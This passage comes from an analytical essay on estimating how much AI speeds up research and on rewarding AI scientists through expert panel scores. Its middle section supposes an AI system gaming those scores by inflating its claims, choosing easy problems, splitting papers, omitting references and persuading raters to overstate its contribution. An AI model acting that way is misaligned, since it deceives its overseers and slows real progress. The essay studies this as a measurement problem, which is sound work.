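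Counting output is easier but even less informative. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated how much more research the extra code might represent. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, one standard economic model gives

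$$\text{researcher speed-up} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not increase. A commonly used adjustment for this reduces a speed-up of 2.8 for researchers to about 1.8 for research as a whole. Both figures are lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if people use it to write code that hardly matters. Kwa's best guess for the researchers' speed-up is about 2.5.

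In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of overall progress had doubled to estimate how much AI speeds up researchers. Training also depends on computing power, so software progress must have sped up by a factor of more than two, perhaps up to three. Software progress needs experiments as well as labour, which implies that researchers sped up by a factor of about four to nine. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra suggests that the figure today may be about ten. Under the allowance that Kwa used, researchers would need to speed up by a factor of only about 3.5 to double the pace of overall progress. Two informed people can therefore agree on the pace and still differ by a factor of about three on how much AI is helping.

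Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. This fits Cotra's estimate, but staff opinions are weak support. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the small sample and the wording, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

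Evidence from other companies adds to the disagreement. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because benchmark tasks are tidy and have clear instructions, unlike much real research.

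### Raising the score without advancing science

A policy trained on a panel's scores could learn to impress the panel much faster than it learned which projects advance science. In the earlier example, detecting a real contribution of 0.2 points took about 5,000 differences. If bolder claims in the system's papers raised the panel's score by 2 points, detecting that effect would take only about 50, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

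The system could also get higher ratings by working on easier problems. Suppose it can spend a quarter on one hard problem, with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 points, or on 20 easy ones worth 0.1 points each. The hard problem is worth 5 points on average, and the easy ones 2 points in total. If the panel cannot yet tell how little the easy results matter and gives each of them half a point, they receive 10 points in total. The system would then abandon the hard problem, which would raise the field's score while slowing its real progress.

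The number of papers is just as easy to raise. Ball notes that young researchers already have an incentive to divide their work into small publishable pieces, and an AI system could do this far more quickly. The panel would then struggle to keep up, as reviewers in software companies have. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools increased coding productivity without a matching rise in finished software. With AI agents, the bottleneck was review, which took longer and led to more revisions.

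More objective measures would not remove the problem. A system rewarded for disruption could leave references out of its papers, and one rewarded for its share of the work could take over tasks that people do better. A system could also exaggerate how much it sped up research by persuading the panel that a discovery would have taken another ten years without its help.

Trainers could respond by assigning the AI to randomly chosen projects and hiding its involvement from the panel, so that claims about its contribution could not sway them. Comparing these projects with the rest would give a fairer estimate of that contribution. But researchers on the other projects would soon read and use the AI's results, which would make its contribution look smaller than it was. Scientists might also resist being in the comparison group, as METR's difficulty in finding programmers willing to work without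 AI suggests.

### Whether large advances would be obvious

A large enough jump would be obvious from the panel's scores, since a gain of 20 points in one quarter would stand out in a single pair. Defenders of the panel might therefore argue that contributions of 0.2 points hardly matter, because everyone will notice if AI transforms a science. But an AI that doubled the field's pace, adding one point a quarter, would still take about 200 independent differences to detect.

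The doubling that METR reported at Anthropic tests this defence in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the acceleration was obvious and was surprised that so many informed observers had missed it. METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The scores of public models were consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and only the scores of unreleased models made that explanation hard to defend. If experts can disagree about a doubling in a field where researchers constantly measure progress, they could easily miss one in ecology or medicine.

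Scientists have also misjudged the state of their own fields. In 1894, Albert Michelson, whose experiment had helped to discredit the aether, said that physicists had discovered all of the more important fundamental laws. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades. Marshall and Warren's ulcer discovery took more than 20 years to win a Nobel Prize. Some discoveries win immediate recognition, as the Higgs boson did, but physicists had been looking for it for decades and knew what finding it would mean.

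Raters can also recognise a great discovery without knowing how much the AI sped it up. If three laboratories were close to the same cure, the one whose AI finished first might get all the credit, even if the cure arrived only a few months sooner. When a correct proof or patients' recovery makes an advance obvious, trainers can reward that result directly. They would need the panel mainly in quarters without such results, when its scores are least informative about what the AI contributed.
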